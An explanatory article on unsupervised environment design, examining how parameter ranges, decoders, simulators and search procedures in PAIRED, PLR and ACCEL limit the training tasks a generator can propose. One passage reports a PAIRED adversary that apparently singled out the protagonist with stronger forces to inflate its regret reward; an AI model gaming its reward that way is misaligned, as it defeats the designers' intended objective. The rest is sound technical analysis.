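# How fixed parameter spaces limit the tasks that automatic environment generators can propose

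## How an environment generator turns parameters into tasks

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of methods in which an algorithm, rather than a person, produces the environments that an artificial agent trains on. The algorithm sets the free parameters of a simulator, such as where the walls of a maze stand, how rough the ground is, or how fast an opponent moves. A person still decides which parameters exist and what values they may take, and this decision limits the tasks the algorithm can propose. Developers usually don't think of it as a rule about tasks when they make it.

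The methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, then the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a number called the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. The return is the sum of the rewards from one attempt, often with later rewards discounted, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. But agents overfit. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *PACE* that performance often drops severely in environments unlike the ones seen in training. Agents therefore need a large and well-chosen supply of training environments.

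### The underspecified environment

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave the problem its name and its standard form. They start from the usual model of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, the partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of a set of actions A, a set of observations O, a set of states S, a transition function T (which gives the probabilities of the next state), an observation function I, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. They then add one item, a set Θ of free parameters, and let the transition function depend on it:

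T : S × A × Θ → Δ(S)

where Δ(S) stands for the probability distributions over states. This is the underspecified environment, and Θ is its parameter space. Fix a setting θ from Θ and an ordinary, fully specified environment results, which the field calls a level. (Strictly, the definition allows a fresh θ at every time step, which matters when the parameters are forces on a robot. In a maze the whole layout is in place before the agent moves.) The model has aged well: Yuan and colleagues' 2026 definition is the same apart from the letter for the parameter set.

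Θ appears in only one place, so the actions, the observations and the reward function are the same in every level. The reward depends on the state, which can include the position of a goal, so moving the goal changes where the agent is rewarded but not what it is rewarded for. Some later definitions are looser. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) lets the reward function and the starting state vary with the level too. This is still unusual enough that *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) could present varying the agent's instructions along with the level as a new step for UED.

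### From a setting to a level

One example environment is a three-by-three grid with one goal and at most two walls. The agent in training, called the student, starts in the top-left corner and can move up, down, left or right. It has ten moves to reach the goal. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 minus 0.05 for each move it used. Otherwise it receives nothing.

A setting has three entries: a cell for the goal (any of the eight besides the start) and a cell for each of the two walls (any of the nine). So Θ holds 8 × 9 × 9 = 648 settings. The teacher, the algorithm that proposes levels, picks one of them, say goal bottom-left, first wall middle-left, second wall centre. The decoder, hand-written code that turns settings into playable levels, then places the start and the goal, followed by the walls one at a time, and skips a wall if its cell is already occupied. (Dennis and colleagues'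 maze builder follows the same convention for walls.) The student plays the resulting level. The two walls block the direct way down, so the shortest route runs along the top row, down the right side and back along the bottom, which takes six moves. The student trains on the outcome, and most teachers also use it to choose the next setting.

Each goal position leaves seven cells for walls. There are 1 + 7 + 21 = 29 ways to place zero, one or two walls in those cells, so the eight goal positions give 232 levels. These levels make up the task space, where a task means whatever the student has to do in a level, including its layout. The task space is smaller than Θ because the order of the two walls doesn't matter and a skipped wall adds nothing to the level. Nine of the 232 levels are unsolvable. In six of them the walls shut the student into its corner, and in the other three they shut the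 goal into a different corner.

Full-size generators work the same way but have more parts. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds training tasks modelled on missions from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Its generator is a function G(T, θ; ξ), where T is now a fixed task template, θ is the set of sampled values and ξ is a random seed that settles the remaining choices. A user might ask for driving tasks with a route of 200 to 500 metres and two to five turns. The generator searches the simulated city for a route that meets both requirements, rejects combinations that do not fit and reports a failure if it finds nothing. A task space can therefore be much smaller than the parameter ranges suggest, and the configuration file does not show its size.

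### Regret, and the difference between possible and likely

The simplest teacher draws settings at random from Θ and pays no attention to the student. This is domain randomization. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes it as a teacher that assigns every level the same utility. Many other teachers look for levels with high regret, which is the best return achievable on a level minus the return the student gets there:

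Regret(θ, π) = V(θ, π\*) − V(θ, π)

V(θ, π) is the expected return of policy π on the level that θ produces, and π\* is the best policy for that level. On the six-move level, the best return is 1 − 6 × 0.05 = 0.70. A student that never finds the goal gets 0 and has a regret of 0.70, while one that reaches it after ten moves gets 0.50 and has a regret of 0.20. Regret is zero on an unsolvable level, where every policy gets 0, and on an easy level that the student already plays perfectly. Maximizing regret therefore steers the teacher away from both kinds of level. In a large simulator, π\* is unknown, so the teacher has to estimate regret, for instance from a second agent's score (as in PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues) or from the best return so far on the same level.

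The choice of teacher changes how often each level comes up. On the toy grid, 2 of the 648 settings produce a particular two-wall level and 5 produce a particular one-wall level, so domain randomization proposes the second two and a half times as often, even though it draws uniformly from Θ. Only two levels require six moves, the one above and its mirror image, and together they come up about once in 162 draws. Unsolvable levels come up once in 36. A regret-seeking teacher could instead propose the six-move levels repeatedly until the student had mastered them.

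No teacher can propose a level with three walls, because none of the 648 settings produces one. Other levels are possible but unlikely. For example, Dennis and colleagues tested their agents on Four Rooms, a simple layout with a number of walls within the training range, but in an arrangement that random placement would be unlikely to produce. A student trained by domain randomization may well never see Four Rooms, but a better teacher could fix that. To produce a level outside the task space, somebody has to change the parameters or the code.

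### Four places where a bound can sit

The most visible bound is the range of a parameter, which on the toy grid is the cap on walls.

| Most walls allowed | Levels | Moves needed on the longest solvable level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 64 | 4 |
| 2 | 232 | 6 |
| 3 | 512 | 6 |
| 7 (no cap) | 1,024 | 6 |

Going from two walls to one removes every level that requires a six-move detour, while adding a third wall more than doubles the number of levels without making the longest route any longer. The number of levels a range allows is therefore a poor guide to what the student must do to solve them. The only way to find out is to work through how the decoder uses the parameter values.

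Ranges of this kind are common. *Kinetix* (2024), which describes a two-dimensional physics simulator of the same name, lists three environment sizes. The small size allows at most five polygons, two circles, one joint and one thruster, while the large size allows twelve polygons, four circles, six joints and two thrusters. The teacher therefore cannot propose a machine with two joints in the small size, however it searches. Later papers also tend to reuse such limits. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026), for example, has the same caps on shapes and thrusters.

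A second limit is what the decoder can build and how it can combine those things. The toy decoder can place walls and a goal, but no value of any existing parameter will make it produce a door. Rules about placement also exclude some levels. The maze generator in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022) takes a 16 by 16 map of walls and open cells, then puts the start and the goal on the two open cells that are furthest apart. It therefore cannot produce a roomy maze with the goal right beside the start, even though none of its parameters specifies distance. If the toy grid used the same rule, with the start kept in its corner, each arrangement of walls would allow at most one goal position, so there would be at most 37 levels instead of 232.

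According to *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), most research uses encodings fitted to one fixed part of a larger environment, such as the edges within a maze. These encodings can be very rich within that part. The paper says that Dennis and colleagues' encoding can describe any maze, which slightly overstates its range, since the version behind their main results places at most 50 walls. Even an encoding that covered all mazes could not describe any other kind of environment.

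A generator also cannot vary anything that was never made a parameter. On the toy grid this includes the size of the grid, the start in the corner, the four moves, the limit of ten moves and the reward for reaching the goal. No setting produces a task in which the student must visit two cells in order or stay away from the goal. In GTAGym a user can change the speed and route of a character that the agent must follow, but the template fixes how far behind the agent may fall (20 metres on foot in the benchmark). Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, notes that the simulator of POET, an obstacle-course generator he helped to build, has no doors, tire swings, swimming or chess, so no search over its obstacle parameters will find them. Writing the environment as a program allows much more to vary, but some things remain fixed. Mitsides and colleagues have a language model write code that alters even the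 combat rules of a game, and a fixed game engine still executes the code. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), another code-writing generator, is similarly limited by its simulation platform.

Finally, the search procedure can limit which tasks a teacher proposes. Many teachers edit levels they already have instead of drawing new ones from Θ each time. The levels they can reach from their starting levels form the reachable set, which may be smaller than the task space. Suppose the toy teacher starts from an empty grid with the goal in the bottom-right corner, and its only edits are adding and removing a wall. It can reach only the 29 levels with that goal. The solvable ones take at most four moves, so the teacher can't reach the six-move levels, even though the decoder could build them. If the teacher could also move the goal, it could reach all 232 levels. The maze editor in *JaxUED* (2024), a software library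 for UED, can move the goal or the agent and add or remove walls.

Poor starting levels limit a generator less than missing edits do. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues started one version of their method from single rooms with one object and one-step instructions, and relied on edits for all further complexity. The edits could add rooms, objects and further steps, and this version ended up doing about as well as versions that started from varied random levels. A search procedure can also favour some levels heavily without excluding the rest. In *No Regrets* (2024), a comparison of UED methods, the editing method ACCEL tended to produce the mazes with the most walls, because its edits can keep adding them, but these mazes required little complicated turning. These tendencies don't show that ACCEL is unable to produce other kinds of maze.

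The four bounds overlap. For example, a range that contains a single value is the same as a fixed part. In practice, the bounds differ in what a developer would have to change to remove them: a number, the decoder, the simulator and its reward, or the teacher's algorithm.

### Why these bounds are implicit

No level in the toy grid takes more than six moves, because of the grid's size and the way the decoder lays out walls. A limit like this, which comes from the encoding rather than from a stated rule about tasks, is an implicit task bound.

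Designers usually choose an encoding for reasons that have little to do with which tasks a student should meet. Dennis and colleagues capped their maze builder at 50 walls, but also tried an encoding that allowed as many walls as there were squares. The mazes that agents solved had an average length of about 2 with this freer encoding, against about 15 with the capped one. They guessed that an untrained teacher produced mostly impossible mazes under the freer encoding, so the agents learned nothing. They kept the cap because it trained better, which ruled out every maze with more than 50 walls. Clune likewise suggests confining a generator to a physics simulator, partly because this makes the search space much smaller and partly because he hopes the skills will be more relevant to the real world. More generally, Mitsides and colleagues observe that most UED methods use low-dimensional parameters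 and search procedures that assume a smooth, well-structured space.

A bound chosen for convenience restricts the teacher as firmly as a prohibition, because the teacher has no action that leads outside the task space, whatever its objective and however long it trains. In one respect the bound is firmer than a rule that a program checks afterwards, since the teacher never produces a forbidden level for the program to catch. The bound offers less protection against changes by developers. Cutting the toy grid's cap from two walls to one to save memory removes every long detour from the student's training, and raising the cap later puts them back. Neither edit looks like a decision about tasks, so there is little reason to expect anyone to review it as one.

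## PAIRED: an adversary that places walls and applies forces

In PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which Yuan and colleagues call the first principled approach to UED, the teacher is a neural network. Training can lead it to mazes that no person thought of, but Dennis and colleagues' maze builder limits it to 50 walls and a fixed list of actions, each of which puts a known kind of object into one of 169 cells.

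### The adversary, the protagonist and the antagonist

*PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) addresses a failure of a simpler trained teacher, the minimax adversary. That adversary's reward is the negative of the student's return, so it does best by making the level impossible. The paper shows a maze in which the adversary has cut the student off from the goal, which leaves the student nothing to learn from.

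PAIRED's solution is to add a second student. Dennis and colleagues call the original student the protagonist, the second one the antagonist and the teacher the adversary. All three start with random policies, and each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary chooses a setting θ, and the decoder builds the level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play that level several times.
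3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret from the two sets of returns.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive the estimate as their reward, the protagonist receives its negative, and all three networks update.

The estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return:

Regret ≈ max U(antagonist's attempts) − mean U(protagonist's attempts)

where U is the return from one attempt. Take the six-move level on the toy grid, and suppose the antagonist's four attempts earn 0, 0.50, 0.70 and 0, while the protagonist's earn 0, 0, 0.50 and 0. The estimate is 0.70 − 0.125 = 0.575. Here it equals the true regret, because one of the antagonist's attempts happened to be perfect.

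Using the best attempt matters when both students are erratic. If each finds the six-move route half the time and otherwise fails, their average returns are equal, so comparing averages would give zero. The protagonist's true regret is 0.35, and with four attempts each, the best-minus-average estimate is about 0.31. Dennis and colleagues report that this estimate was less noisy and better at rewarding the adversary for hard but solvable levels.

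Like true regret, the estimate is zero on an impossible level. It also rewards the adversary more for easy levels at first. In the maze experiments, a student that reaches the goal after M of its T permitted steps receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/T. With a limit of 250 steps, the reward is 0.964 for a ten-step maze and 0.64 for a hundred-step maze. If the antagonist solves both and the protagonist solves neither, the adversary receives more reward for the short maze. Once the protagonist has learned the short maze, the adversary no longer gets a reward for it and has to propose harder ones.

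Step 4 describes the published algorithm, but the experiments did not always follow it. In the runs that measured how complex the mazes became, only the adversary trained on regret, while the two students trained on the ordinary maze reward. Dennis and colleagues found that this produced more complex behaviour, and suspected that regret was too noisy for the students because it depends on the performance of another agent, which a student cannot see. In the runs that tested transfer to new mazes, the students also trained on regret.

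The adversary gets zero reward for a solvable maze that neither student can solve, just as it does for an impossible one. The antagonist's current ability therefore also limits which mazes the adversary has reason to propose. According to *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), which applies PAIRED to generated web pages, the adversary cannot keep training the protagonist if the antagonist stops improving. Dennis and colleagues had the same worry and tried replacing the fixed antagonist with whichever agent in a population scored best. The resulting mazes were no more complex, possibly because the adversary no longer had a consistent antagonist to coordinate with.

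### The maze generator

Each maze is a grid of 15 × 15 tiles. A border of wall takes up the edge, which leaves 13 × 13 = 169 cells. The adversary builds a maze in 52 actions, each of which picks one of these cells. The first action places the agent, the second places the goal, and each of the other 50 places a block of wall. If a block's cell is already occupied, the action does nothing, so a maze can have fewer than 50 blocks. If the adversary puts the goal on top of the agent, the program moves the goal to a random cell. Before each action, the adversary sees the maze so far, the step number and a list of 50 random numbers, which let the same policy build different mazes.

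The size of the task space follows directly. There are 169 cells for the agent and 168 for the goal, and any selection of up to 50 of the remaining 167 cells can hold walls. Leaving aside which way the agent faces at the start, the number of mazes is

169 × 168 × Σₖ₌₀⁵⁰ C(167, k) ≈ 6 × 10⁴⁷

where C(167, k) is the number of ways to choose k cells out of 167. The adversary has far more action sequences than this, 169⁵² or about 7 × 10¹¹⁵, because it can place the same walls in any order and waste actions on occupied cells.

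No training run could visit more than a tiny fraction of this space, but the 50-block cap still excludes most possible mazes. Without it there would be about 5 × 10⁵⁴ mazes, and the cap leaves roughly one in nine million of them. The loss is smaller than that ratio suggests, because the average maze without a cap is half wall, and in most such mazes the agent can't reach the goal. A cap of 25 blocks, which some later experiments use, leaves about 10³⁴ mazes.

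Each of these mazes contains only one agent, one goal and some walls, with no doors, keys or moving obstacles. None is larger than 13 by 13 inside its border, and they reward the agent only for reaching the goal quickly. MiniGrid, the underlying simulator, has doors and objects to pick up, but the adversary has no action that places them. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that MiniGrid gives agents seven actions, of which the mazes use only three: turn left, turn right and move forward.

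The encoding that Dennis and colleagues rejected, which had no cap on walls, also shows how much the details of a decoder can matter. The adversary went through the 169 cells in order and chose one of four actions at each: place the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. If it placed the agent or the goal a second time, the object moved to the new cell. An adversary that picks among the four actions at random, as an untrained one roughly does, would keep moving both objects until the end of the sweep, and about 95% of the time both would finish among the last 13 cells. Dennis and colleagues attributed this encoding's poor results to impossible mazes, and they may be right. But the rule about repeated placement would also have put the goal very close to the agent in most early mazes, which fits the average solved path of about two steps. So although this encoding could describe more mazes than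 the capped one, an untrained adversary using it would have mostly proposed mazes from a small part of that range.

The block budget also complicates the comparison between PAIRED and random mazes. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) report that the random baseline in the original experiments had 25 blocks, half as many as PAIRED's adversary. When they gave both methods 50 blocks, PAIRED did worse than random placement, and students trained on random mazes solved almost all of the test mazes. PAIRED also did worse when both methods had 25 blocks, though this was after 250 million training steps, compared with three billion in the original experiments. At least part of PAIRED's original advantage therefore probably came from its wider parameter range. Raising the budget for random mazes from 25 to 50 blocks seems to have helped students more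 than using a trained adversary did.

### How the mazes change during training

Dennis and colleagues tracked the number of blocks in each maze, the length of the shortest route to the goal, and the length of the shortest route in the mazes that the student solved. Over five runs, PAIRED's mazes started with few blocks and short routes, and both measures rose as the students improved, as did the length of the solved routes. Under domain randomization, the mazes stayed the same on average because the sampling doesn't change. Students trained with the minimax adversary ended up solving routes about as long as those solved by students trained with domain randomization.

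The set of possible tasks stays the same throughout training, even though these curves seem to show it growing. The untrained adversary could have produced the most intricate maze from the last day of training if it had happened to pick the same 52 cells.

The part of the space that the adversary uses can also shrink. Mediratta and colleagues trained PAIRED on mazes whose block budget varied at random between 0 and 60, and found that the mazes became sparser during training. They attributed this to a collapse in entropy, meaning that the adversary's choices concentrated on a narrow set of designs. This collapse could plausibly make mazes sparser because a second block in an occupied cell has no effect in the decoder, so an adversary that keeps choosing the same few cells wastes most of its blocks.

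Part of the trouble is that the adversary is hard to train. It makes dozens of choices before receiving a single reward for the whole maze, and that reward depends on two students who are also changing. Mediratta and colleagues added a bonus for keeping the adversary's and the students' choices varied. The mazes became more complex again, and average success on the test mazes rose from 21% to 52%. The bonus didn't change the parameters or the decoder, so the improvement came entirely from better use of the same space.

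PAIRED did worse in a car-racing simulator, where the adversary draws a closed track by choosing 12 control points for a curve. Jiang and colleagues found that the adversary settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. In Mediratta and colleagues' runs, the tracks became much simpler after about two million steps, and after five million the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist found easy. Because the antagonist kept outperforming the protagonist, the adversary kept earning reward without designing anything harder. The parameter space contained plenty of difficult tracks, and training on tracks sampled from it at random produced a much better driver.

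### Extra forces on a simulated hopper

Dennis and colleagues also tested parameters that change at every time step, using the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. The adversary adds a torque, or twisting force, to each of the robot's joints. This torque can be at most a fraction α of the robot's own strength. The agents trained for 100 iterations without an adversary, then for 300 iterations with one as α rose from 0.1 to 1.0. Training then continued with α at 1.0.

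If the robot's and the adversary's torques add together, and the adversary's is capped at α times the robot's maximum, a robot that anticipates the adversary's torque can cancel it and still have at least 1 − α of its own maximum left at each joint. That is at least 90% at α = 0.1, but it may be nothing at α = 1.0.

Both PAIRED's adversary and a minimax adversary lowered the agent's reward by making the task harder. After iteration 300, the minimax adversary drove the reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary could apply the same torques, but it left the task feasible, and the agent kept earning reward. The PAIRED agents also coped better when the robot's mass and the friction were later changed.

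Dennis and colleagues describe the constraints on the adversaries as removed after iteration 300, but a cap of 1.0 remained, and neither adversary could ever push a joint harder than the robot itself could. However, the cap was no longer tight enough to protect the agent from a hostile adversary.

### A hard limit compared with an incentive

While α was low, the minimax adversary could not make the task impossible, because the torques it needed were outside the parameter space. This limit holds for any teacher, and a developer can check it by reading the code that applies the torque. But someone has to know where to set the limit, and setting it too low removes useful practice along with the impossible cases. Dennis and colleagues' main argument for PAIRED on the hopper is that it did not need such careful tuning.

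PAIRED instead keeps the impossible settings in the parameter space, and the adversary learns to avoid them because they give it no reward. Until it learns this, it proposes them freely. The incentive to avoid them also weakens as the protagonist catches up with the antagonist. In the runs that measured maze complexity, the program raised negative regret to zero, so the adversary got zero reward both for an impossible maze and for one on which the protagonist beat the antagonist. If the protagonist came to match the antagonist everywhere, every maze would give about zero reward, and the adversary would have little reason to prefer solvable ones.

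An adversary may also widen the gap in returns in ways its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a failed attempt by the PAIRED team to train a robot while the adversary changed the resistance of a joint during each episode. The adversary seemed to tell the two students apart, and applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist while making things easier for the antagonist. The researchers never established how it told them apart. The two students may have begun to reach different states, which would have let the adversary identify the student from the current state. When the adversary treats the students differently, they are no longer playing the same level, so the gap in their returns no longer estimates regret.

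In the published hopper experiment, the adversary observes only the time step, not the robot's state, and both students receive the same torques, so it cannot single out the protagonist even if doing so would increase its reward.

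## Prioritized level replay and ACCEL: selecting and editing levels

Prioritized level replay (PLR) draws levels at random, without a trained adversary, scores each one from the student's attempt at it, and replays the high-scoring levels. ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) does the same, but also makes small changes to the replayed levels. PLR can propose only levels that its random generator can draw. ACCEL's edits can produce levels outside this range, and the published rules for its maze experiments allow edits to exceed the generator's limit on blocks.

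### Scoring and replaying random levels

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, assume very little about the generator. Given an identifier such as a random seed, it has to return a level, and the same identifier has to bring back the same level later. Each episode then goes as follows:

1. The program decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay an old one.
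2. It gets a new level from the generator, or picks one from its store.
3. The student plays the level, and the program updates the level's score and the time of its last use.

When the program replays, it picks a stored level with probability

P_replay = (1 − ρ) · P_S + ρ · P_C

where the constant ρ sets the balance between two distributions. P_S favours high scores: the program ranks the stored levels and gives the level at rank r a weight of (1/r)^(1/β), where β is another constant. P_C favours levels that the student hasn't played for a while, because their scores date from an earlier version of the student. Later maze experiments set both ρ and β to 0.3. With a large store, the top-ranked level then takes about 61% of replays for as long as it keeps its rank.

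The score comes from the student's own prediction errors. Besides choosing actions, the student's network predicts the return it will get from any state s onward. Call this prediction V̂(s). The temporal-difference error at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward. It measures how much better or worse the step turned out than the student had predicted. The 2020 version of PLR combined these errors over the rest of the episode and averaged their size, ignoring the sign. A year later, in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang and colleagues kept only the pleasant surprises. Their score is the positive value loss:

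score = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ , 0 )

Here T is the length of the episode, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets how much later errors count.

If γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum is the student's actual return from step t onward minus the return it had predicted. Suppose the student predicts 0.20 at every step of the six-move level on the toy grid. If it finds the shortest route, it gets 0.70, which is 0.50 above the prediction at each step, so the level scores 0.50. If it fails, it gets 0 and the positive value loss is 0, while the older score would be 0.20. An unsolvable level would also score 0.20 under the older rule until the student learned to predict 0 there, but it scores 0 from the start under the newer rule.

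But a solvable level that the student has never solved also scores zero, even though its true regret is 0.70. PAIRED has the same problem when neither student can solve a maze. Yuan and colleagues describe an alternative score as less biased. It subtracts the prediction at the start from the best return so far on that level. If the student solved the six-move level once and has failed ever since, this score stays at 0.50. It doesn't help with levels the student has never solved.

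The 2021 paper made a second change, which produced robust PLR. The student still plays each new random level so that the program can score it, but it trains only on replayed levels. This change gives PLR an equilibrium guarantee like PAIRED's.

### What selection can and cannot change

*minimax* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), a software library for UED, divides the teacher's work between a generator, which makes levels, and a curator, which picks among them. Domain randomization uses a random generator and PAIRED uses a trained one, both without a curator. PLR combines a random generator with a curator. Only the generator chooses settings from Θ.

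PLR cannot give the student a level that its generator could not produce. The store starts empty and is filled only with levels from the generator, and every replay comes from the store. This holds for any scoring method, store size or replay rule.

On the toy grid, suppose the generator places at most one wall. It can draw 64 levels, none of which takes more than four moves, so PLR can never show the student a six-move level. With a cap of two walls, 4 of the 648 equally likely settings produce a six-move level, so one comes up about once in 162 draws. Once one has been drawn, PLR can replay it as often as its score justifies.

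Changing the probability of sampling each level can help a lot. The 2020 experiments used Procgen, a benchmark of 16 procedurally generated video games, with 200 training levels per game in the main setting. PLR improved generalization on 10 of the 16 games compared with sampling the same levels uniformly.

The way a random generator picks a number can affect how well agents perform, even when the limits are the same. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, which introduced ACCEL, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained agents to cross a 7 × 7 grid with deadly lava tiles. They tried two random generators, both limited to 20 lava tiles. One drew the number of tiles from a binomial distribution, which concentrates around its average, and the other drew it evenly from 0 to 20. On test levels with 20 tiles, agents trained by domain randomization averaged 0.06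 with the first generator and 0.23 with the second.

Selection works less well when good levels are very rare. As a student improves, fewer random levels are useful to it, and PLR can only use one if the generator happens to produce it. PLR can replay a maze with a useful corridor, but it can't edit that maze to make new levels.

### ACCEL's loop

ACCEL adds an editing step to robust PLR:

1. The program draws some levels from a generator, scores them and puts them in the store.
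2. In each later round, it either draws a new level to score or replays a stored one.
3. After a replay, on which the student trains, the program makes a few random edits to the level.
4. The student plays the edited level without training on it, and the program stores the level if its score is high enough.

An edited level can be replayed and edited again, so changes build up. In the maze experiments, the store held 4,000 levels, 80% of rounds were replays, and each round of editing made five edits. Parker-Holder and colleagues traced one maze to its 63rd generation, which allows for up to 315 edits. They tested four saved versions of the student on mazes from this lineage. All four could solve the maze from generation 27, but only the two with the most training got a high return on the one from generation 63.

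The method assumes that regret varies smoothly with the parameters, so that a small change to a high-regret level tends to produce another high-regret level. This is only roughly true of mazes, where a single block can seal off the goal. The scoring step discards edited levels with low regret, so the edits can be crude. An editor trained to maximize the score did slightly worse than random edits, averaging 74% success on the test mazes compared with 79%.

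When the researchers replaced the edits with an equal number of extra random levels, success fell to 58%, so the gain came from editing and not from scoring more levels. The experiment doesn't show why editing helped, because edits make rare mazes more likely and can also produce mazes that the random generator cannot.

### Limits in the sampler and limits in the editor

Suppose again that the toy generator can place at most one wall, and that ACCEL's editor can add a wall, remove a wall or move the goal. If the editor has no limit on the number of walls, ACCEL can reach all 1,024 levels possible on the grid, including those that take six moves. If the editor cannot add a second wall, ACCEL can reach only the generator's 64 levels. Both numbers are the same when ACCEL starts from empty grids, because the editor can move the goal.

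The maze experiments have a limit of this kind. The random generator for domain randomization and PLR places between 0 and 60 blocks. ACCEL starts from empty rooms. According to the appendix on editing, an edit can add or remove a block or move the goal. If a new block lands on the agent or the goal, the program moves that object to a random place after the other edits. These rules do not limit the number of blocks.

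With these edits, a program could clear any maze, put the agent and the goal in any two cells, and then add walls in any pattern. It could therefore reach all of the roughly 5 × 10⁵⁴ mazes in the uncapped space, while the random generator can draw only about one in 5,800 of them. For example, a student could train on an edited maze with 61 blocks, which the generator's settings rule out.

Later software has the same structure. The documentation of *AMaze*, the maze environment in the minimax library, lists the number of walls as a setting for random placement and as the maximum a trained teacher can place. The maze itself is a map with one true-or-false entry per cell, so it can hold any number of walls. To apply a limit of 60 walls to every teacher, a developer would also have to enforce it in the editor or in the code that loads the map.

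An ordinary run of edits can take a maze past 60 blocks. Suppose each edit picks one of the 169 cells at random and makes it wall or open with equal chance. Starting from an empty room, and with no selection, mazes have 60 blocks on average after about 210 edits, or 42 generations of five. The average then drifts towards half the cells being wall. Selection probably slows this at high densities, since so many of these mazes are impossible. Parker-Holder and colleagues report that ACCEL's final mazes had significantly more blocks and longer solution paths than those of the other methods, despite starting with no blocks. This result is consistent with mazes crossing the 60-block limit but doesn't prove that it happened often, because ACCEL's average could be well above PLR's without exceeding 60.

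In practice, ACCEL reaches fewer levels than its edits allow. It can only build on levels that scored well enough to enter the store, so it may never find a good maze if the mazes leading to it are all trivial or impossible. The store can also fill with versions of the same few levels. In the lava experiments, the researchers compared a store of 4,000 levels with no fresh random levels to a store of 10,000 levels with 10% fresh random levels. In the smaller store, a larger share of the high-regret levels descended from ten ancestors, and the student did worse on the test levels.

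The starting generator can affect training even when it doesn't change which levels ACCEL can reach. In the mazes this effect was small. Agents trained with ACCEL solved 90% of test attempts when it started from empty rooms and 88% when it started from the 0-to-60 generator, while agents trained with robust PLR solved 71%. Easy starting levels helped much more on the walking task described below.

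ACCEL's lead over PLR in mazes mostly disappeared in later experiments. In the 2023 reimplementation by Jiang and colleagues, ACCEL solved 83% and robust PLR 82%. In Yuan and colleagues' 2026 experiments, both averaged 65%. Part of the reason may be that the 2026 random generator makes 100 attempts to place a block, so PLR already had dense mazes to choose from. Access to mazes beyond the generator's limit has not reliably produced better students.

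### The walker with five and eight parameters

In ACCEL's second main test, a simulated two-legged robot has to walk across rough ground. POET's experiments described the terrain with five parameters: the minimum and maximum height of stumps, the minimum and maximum width of pits, and the roughness of the ground. Parker-Holder and colleagues added three more, the minimum and maximum height of stairs and the number of steps. A setting fixes these eight values, and a random seed then determines the individual obstacles. PLR stores both so that it can replay exactly the same terrain.

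An ACCEL edit raises or lowers one of the eight parameters by a step, such as 0.2 for stump height. The paper lists a maximum for each parameter, and random levels stay below it, but the paper doesn't specify whether edits are also limited to that maximum. If they aren't, stumps could in principle keep growing, the same problem as with the maze blocks.

With eight parameters, ACCEL reached close to 75% of optimal performance (defined as a return of 300) after 30,000 training updates, almost three times the result for PLR, the next-best method. Averaged over all six test terrains, ACCEL's return was only about twice PLR's, because both methods did well on the easy, nearly flat terrain.

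| Method | Eight parameters: mean return on six terrains | Five parameters: success on terrain with mixed obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACCEL | 203 | 65% |
| PLR | 103 | 21% |
| ALP-GMM | 79 | 20% |

ALP-GMM, an older method, tracks where in the parameter space the student is making progress and samples more settings from there. Its original experiments on the walker used two parameters, and Parker-Holder and colleagues note that it performs poorly with eight.

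Random sampling is likely to produce useful terrain less often as the number of parameters grows. Suppose a beginner can learn only from terrain where every parameter is in the lowest fifth of its range. With two independent parameters, one random setting in 25 qualifies. With five, one in 3,125 does, and with eight, about one in 390,000. A beginner can learn from a larger share of real terrain than this, but Parker-Holder and colleagues explain the other methods' weak results similarly, saying that much of the space is of no use for learning. On terrain that is too hard, a student may learn to stand still, because it loses 100 points for falling.

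ACCEL avoids this by starting with low obstacles and raising them gradually. When it started from the full ranges instead, its mean return fell from 203 to 141, which was still higher than PLR's. On the mixed-obstacle terrain, ACCEL's student scored 236 points, close to the 239 of a student trained only on that terrain for a billion steps, so a better curriculum may not have been able to raise the score much further.

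These results don't isolate the effect of adding parameters. The eight-parameter runs lasted 30,000 updates and the five-parameter runs 50,000, the table's two columns measure different things, and ALP-GMM's two-parameter results come from a different paper. ACCEL did about three times as well as PLR on the mixed obstacles in both spaces, so its advantage doesn't appear to depend on the extra three parameters. The results do suggest that methods which sample from the whole space perform poorly with eight parameters, and that starting small and editing helps. This gives designers a practical reason to keep parameter spaces small, even if they don't want to limit the tasks.

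### The spaces that recent methods use

Most of the recent work improves how the teacher searches. PACE, the 2026 method of Yuan and colleagues, stands for Parameter Change Environment Design, but the parameters in question are the weights of the student's network, not the settings of the simulator. The program makes a trial update of the student on a level and measures how far the weights move:

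score = (1/α) · ‖w_new − w_old‖²

where w stands for the weights and α for the size of the learning step. The argument for this score starts from the usual first-order approximation, in which the improvement on a level is about the gradient times the change in weights. If the change is α times the gradient, the improvement works out to the formula above. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this relies on idealized assumptions, and real training algorithms do not take such simple steps.

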